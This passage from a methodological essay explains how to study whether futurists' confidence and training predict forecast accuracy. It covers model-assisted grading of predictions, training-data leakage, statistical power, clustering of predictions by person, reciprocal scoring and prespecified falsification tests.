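Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes an attempt to automate two of the steps, extracting predictions and scoring them. Spicer gave OpenAI's o1 model a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already graded. The model found 15 predictions, which covered ten of the 14 that Arb had found. Seven of those ten received the same score from the model as from Arb on Arb's three-point scale for correctness. The model missed two predictions about birth rates, one about a space station, and one about a return to the Moon. Spicer suspects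 that it left out the birth-rate predictions as unrelated to technology and merged the other two with similar predictions about space.

This is encouraging but very limited evidence. Agreement on seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the model might agree less often on a new text. The number of predictions found in the same article varied between runs, from 12 to 17 with o1 and from 6 to 17 with an earlier model. Spicer did not try to grade difficulty. Arb's grades had also been public since 2022, so the model may have seen them in training.

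Spicer asked readers whose record to grade next when he announced the work in January 2025, in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* Asking readers is a good way to find records people care about, but choosing a study's forecasters this way would again select for fame.

Later work has found two problems with using models as blind raters. One is that removing names may not hide who wrote a passage. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), models and human researchers tried to pick the author of an anonymous scientific text from a few candidates in closely related fields. The models' first choice was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the researchers. A writer like Kurzweil may be easier to recognise than the average scientist, because models have probably read a great deal by and about him.

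Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, found that rewriting a news article could make its author harder to identify while keeping the meaning. Forecasts could be rewritten this way for the people or models judging outcomes, who need only the claim and its date, but not for those judging certainty, because changing "will" to "is likely to" would change what they are supposed to measure.

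The other problem is that a model's training data often includes what happened. A model needs that information to grade outcomes, but should not use it to judge how hard a 1995 prediction looked in 1995. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't reliably solve this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably separate what was known before a given date from what came later. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) found that models struggled even with simpler tasks about the order of familiar events, although those that reasoned at length did much better. Date limits on web searches also let later information through. In one example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a search meant to exclude later results returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because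 of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Researchers can test whether a model's forecasts draw on memory of the outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures how strongly a model seems to recall the outcome for a particular company and date. If its forecasts are more accurate when recall is stronger, memory is probably inflating its apparent skill. For one model, this link disappeared for events after December 2023, when its training data ended. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports signs of contamination in a newer model, GPT-5.5.

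A simpler safeguard is to test the method on events that happened after the model's training data ended. Karvetski and colleagues applied the formula they had built from the 2011–15 tournament to questions that resolved in summer 2025, almost two years after their model's cutoff. The formula's correlation with forecasters' accuracy fell only from .51 to .46, so memorised outcomes probably explain little of their main result.

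Language models are cheap enough to make this worthwhile. Using them to score all 55,463 explanations for sixty patterns cost about $400. In a study of futurists, it is probably safest for models to extract predictions and suggest outcome grades, and for people to check a random sample. People should also judge how difficult each prediction was, using documents from the time, though they, like the models, may know the outcome.

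### How many forecasters and predictions?

The number of forecasters needed depends on how strong a link the researcher wants to detect. A study has 80% power if it would find a real link of a given size four times out of five. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number needed for a correlation r is approximately

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

| Correlation in the data | Forecasters needed for 80% power |
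|---|---|
| .1 | 783 |
| .2 | 194 |
| .3 | 85 |
| .4 | 47 |

*How Accurate Are Political Pundits' Forecasts?* (Low 2011) reports that, among 26 pundits, those with law degrees were less accurate than the others. In a group that small, a few lawyers with unlucky forecasts could produce this result, and a study has 80% power only to detect correlations of about .53 or more.

Each forecaster also needs enough predictions. If someone has a true hit rate of 30%, the hit rate measured from 20 independent predictions has a standard error of

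√(0.30 × 0.70 / 20) ≈ 0.10, or about 10 percentage points.

The measured rate could therefore easily be 15% or 45%. The next table assumes that forecasters' true hit rates average 30% and typically differ from that by 10 points:

| Predictions per forecaster | Standard error at a 30% hit rate | Reliability of the measured hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 points | .50 |
| 50 | 6 points | .71 |
| 100 | 5 points | .83 |

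This fits the estimate in *The forecasting proficiency test* that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The futurist study can use fewer questions because it compares groups and doesn't need to identify the best individual.

Unreliable measures make a real link look weaker. On average, the correlation in the data equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the two reliabilities' product. If the measures of certainty and accuracy both have a reliability of .5, a true correlation of .4 shows up as

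.4 × √(.5 × .5) = .2.

The researcher then needs 194 forecasters to detect the link, compared with 47 if her measures were perfect. She may well save money by hiring more raters instead of recruiting more forecasters. If she hires enough raters to raise the reliability of the certainty measure to .8, the expected correlation rises to about .25 and she needs only about 120 forecasters.

### Why predictions by one person are not independent

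One person's predictions share assumptions, so they tend to succeed or fail together. When computer speeds stopped rising at the old rate, many of Kurzweil's predictions failed for the same reason. If any two of a forecaster's predictions have a correlation of only .1, 20 predictions provide about as much information as seven independent ones. The standard error of a 30% hit rate then rises from 10 percentage points to about 17.

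Treating every prediction as a separate piece of evidence can also make one person's record look like a trend. Suppose ten futurists make 100 predictions each, and five of them have degrees. Nine get 30% right, and the tenth, who is self-taught and has a bad theory, gets none right. The futurists with degrees then have a hit rate of 30%, and the others 24%. This gap is statistically significant if the 1,000 predictions are treated as independent, but not if the test compares the ten people. Comparing people gives the right result, because the gap comes entirely from one futurist.

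The analysis should therefore group predictions by person. A suitable model is

log-odds of success = log-odds informed people expected + a + b₁C + b₂T + b₃(C × T) + field + horizon + u.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. C is how certain the person sounds on average, T is their training, and *field* and *horizon* account for differences between subjects and between short-range and long-range predictions. The last term, u, is the person's tendency to do better or worse than the other terms imply, and is the same for all their predictions. The constant a accounts for informed people having been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall.

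If b₁ is negative, people who sound more certain do worse. For example, if b₁ were −0.3 per standard deviation of certainty, one more standard deviation would lower a 30% chance of success to about 24%. If T is 1 for trained people and 0 for others, a positive b₃ would mean that certainty does less harm, or more good, when the person is trained. A critic who excuses certainty in a professor but not in an amateur seems to believe this. The interaction is hard to test because detecting one as large as a main effect takes about four times as many forecasters in an evenly divided sample.

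The researcher should use a separate version of T for credentials, subject knowledge and forecasting training, and should fit the model for credentials both with and without controlling for subject knowledge. A degree may improve forecasts by teaching people the subject, and controlling for knowledge would hide that benefit. The model that controls for knowledge is still useful because it shows whether a degree improves forecasts beyond what subject knowledge explains.

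The study should also test living forecasters for overprecision, using unrelated questions. The results would show whether people who sound sure are too sure, and whether sounding sure or being too sure is associated with bad technology forecasts.

### Forecasts that fall due in decades

None of this works for a prediction about 2100. Near-term indicators, such as laboratory results expected within five years, help only if people with different long-range views give them different probabilities. The olympiad forecasts by Yudkowsky and Christiano show how hard such indicators are to find. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) also describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive.

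Another idea is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong forecasting records into separate teams. Each person's prize depends on how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and try to be accurate, her best strategy is to do the same.

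The danger is that everybody settles on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They can all answer zero without any work, all answer 100 million after a quick search, or all answer 500 million after careful modelling. Any of these would win the prize, because all three people agree. But if one of them always does the careful modelling, and the other two know this and expect such modelling to lead everyone to the same answer, they can match her only by doing it too.

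In an experiment in June 2021, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. All of them forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third for prizes that the researchers awarded at random. The table gives the median error of each group on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

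| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for the central forecasts, and slightly but significantly worse for the full range. These results show that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to forecast carefully. But the questions resolved within four weeks, so the experiment can't show that skilled forecasters agree on the right answers to questions about 2100.

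Reciprocal scoring would be a poor way to test the claim about futurists, because it penalises anyone who is right when the panel is wrong. If researchers had scored the olympiad question by closeness to the superforecasters' 2.3%, Yudkowsky's 16% would have earned a worse score than Christiano's 8%, even though AI systems did win gold. A self-taught futurist with an unusual but correct idea would look like a bad forecaster for the same reason. Karger and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, since people have a reason to ignore information that they think the other team lacks. They propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that people can look up, but not with arguments that most of the panel would reject.

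The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 in the 2022 tournament were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The simplest approach, trusting the long-range forecasts of people with good short-range records, would therefore do little to help us choose between high and low estimates of risk.

That doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over longer periods, because nobody yet knows whose long-range forecasts are right. If skill did carry over, accurate forecasters' estimates should tend to cluster near the truth, but this would produce no correlation if the truth lay near the middle of everyone's estimates. The test may also have missed a modest link. Even if the analysis had included all 169 participants, it would have had 80% power only for correlations of about .21 or more, and it would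 have missed some stronger ones because the accuracy scores were unreliable.

Once the questions due in 2030 resolve, researchers can run a better test by comparing the same people's accuracy over about three years and about eight. They could run a similar test on the old predictions in the futurist study by checking whether people who did well on five-year forecasts also did well on twenty-year ones.

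### What would count against the claim?

Before she sees the results, the researcher should decide what size of correlation between certainty and accuracy would be too small to matter. Suppose she sets the threshold at .2. If 194 forecasters show a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.14 to .14, which would rule out a correlation that matters if both measures were perfectly reliable. If each measure has a reliability of only .5, the interval for the true correlation is twice as wide, from about −.28 to .28, and still includes correlations she cares about. With 400 forecasters, it would run from about −.20 to .20, just narrow enough to rule them out.

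A result like that, or one in which confident people did better than cautious ones, would count against the claim about confidence. If confident people did worse, but the gap disappeared once the model controlled for the difficulty of their predictions, confidence would still be a warning sign for a reader who knows nothing else about a forecaster, but not for one who can see how bold the predictions are. If the link appeared only among famous futurists, the way people become famous would probably explain it.

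The claim about training would fail in its usual form if self-taught people who know their subject did as well as equally knowledgeable graduates. Critics could still object to futurists who don't know the subject if the study found that they did worse. The claim would fail more completely if credentials, knowledge and forecasting training all made no difference.

With three kinds of training, several measures of confidence and more than one grading rule, some comparisons will look significant by chance. The researcher should publish her main comparison in advance, as Karvetski and colleagues did, and report the results under both strict and lenient grading. If confident futurists do worse only under strict grading, which counts near misses as failures, then they are bad at dates and details, a narrower fault than critics usually allege.
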